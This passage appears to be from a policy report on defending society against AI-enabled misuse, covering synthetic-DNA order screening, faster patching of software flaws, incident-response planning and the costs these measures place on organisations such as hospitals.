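All these rules require someone to find a dangerous capability or the person using it, but some protections require neither. A person who wants to build a virus with an AI's help may need to order synthetic DNA, which specialised companies make from a digital sequence. These companies can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason for it. The same checks apply whether the advice came from a frontier model, an old model with a new scaffold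 or an open-weight model on a private computer.

Goemans and colleagues point to the US AI Action Plan of 2025, which requires federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers with robust screening. This gives suppliers a commercial reason to screen, but it does not bind privately funded buyers, who can look for a supplier that screens less strictly. AI could also weaken screening by helping someone design a harmful sequence that resembles nothing on the screening list. Microsoft's paper calls for stronger screening of customers and sequences.

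In cybersecurity, the equivalent is to repair systems before many attackers can exploit them. Microsoft wants governments and companies to fix known flaws faster, strengthen critical infrastructure and give defenders better AI tools in the period between a frontier breakthrough and its wider spread. That period may be short. If the price of attacks fell as quickly as the price of achieving a given benchmark score did in the study by Gundlach and colleagues, an attack that cost $10,000 today would cost between $100 and $400 in two years. Developers can help by warning software makers as soon as they see a new ability, before deciding whether it crosses a threshold.

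Other risks have no single supplier to regulate. AISI's societal resilience programme studies, among other things, whether autonomous agents could destabilise financial markets. Goemans and colleagues also want companies to share privacy-protecting statistics on how people use their models, so that governments can see which parts of society need protection first.

Preparation also includes deciding who will respond when an attack succeeds. Microsoft recommends rehearsing for severe incidents and setting up secure channels for sharing warnings. It also recommends keeping confidential discussions of near misses separate from mandatory incident reports, since companies may share less if every warning could lead to a penalty.

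These measures take time and money, and much of the cost falls on organisations that did nothing to create the danger. A hospital with old software may need years to replace it, and must pay whether the new threat came from a better model or from a better way of using an existing one.
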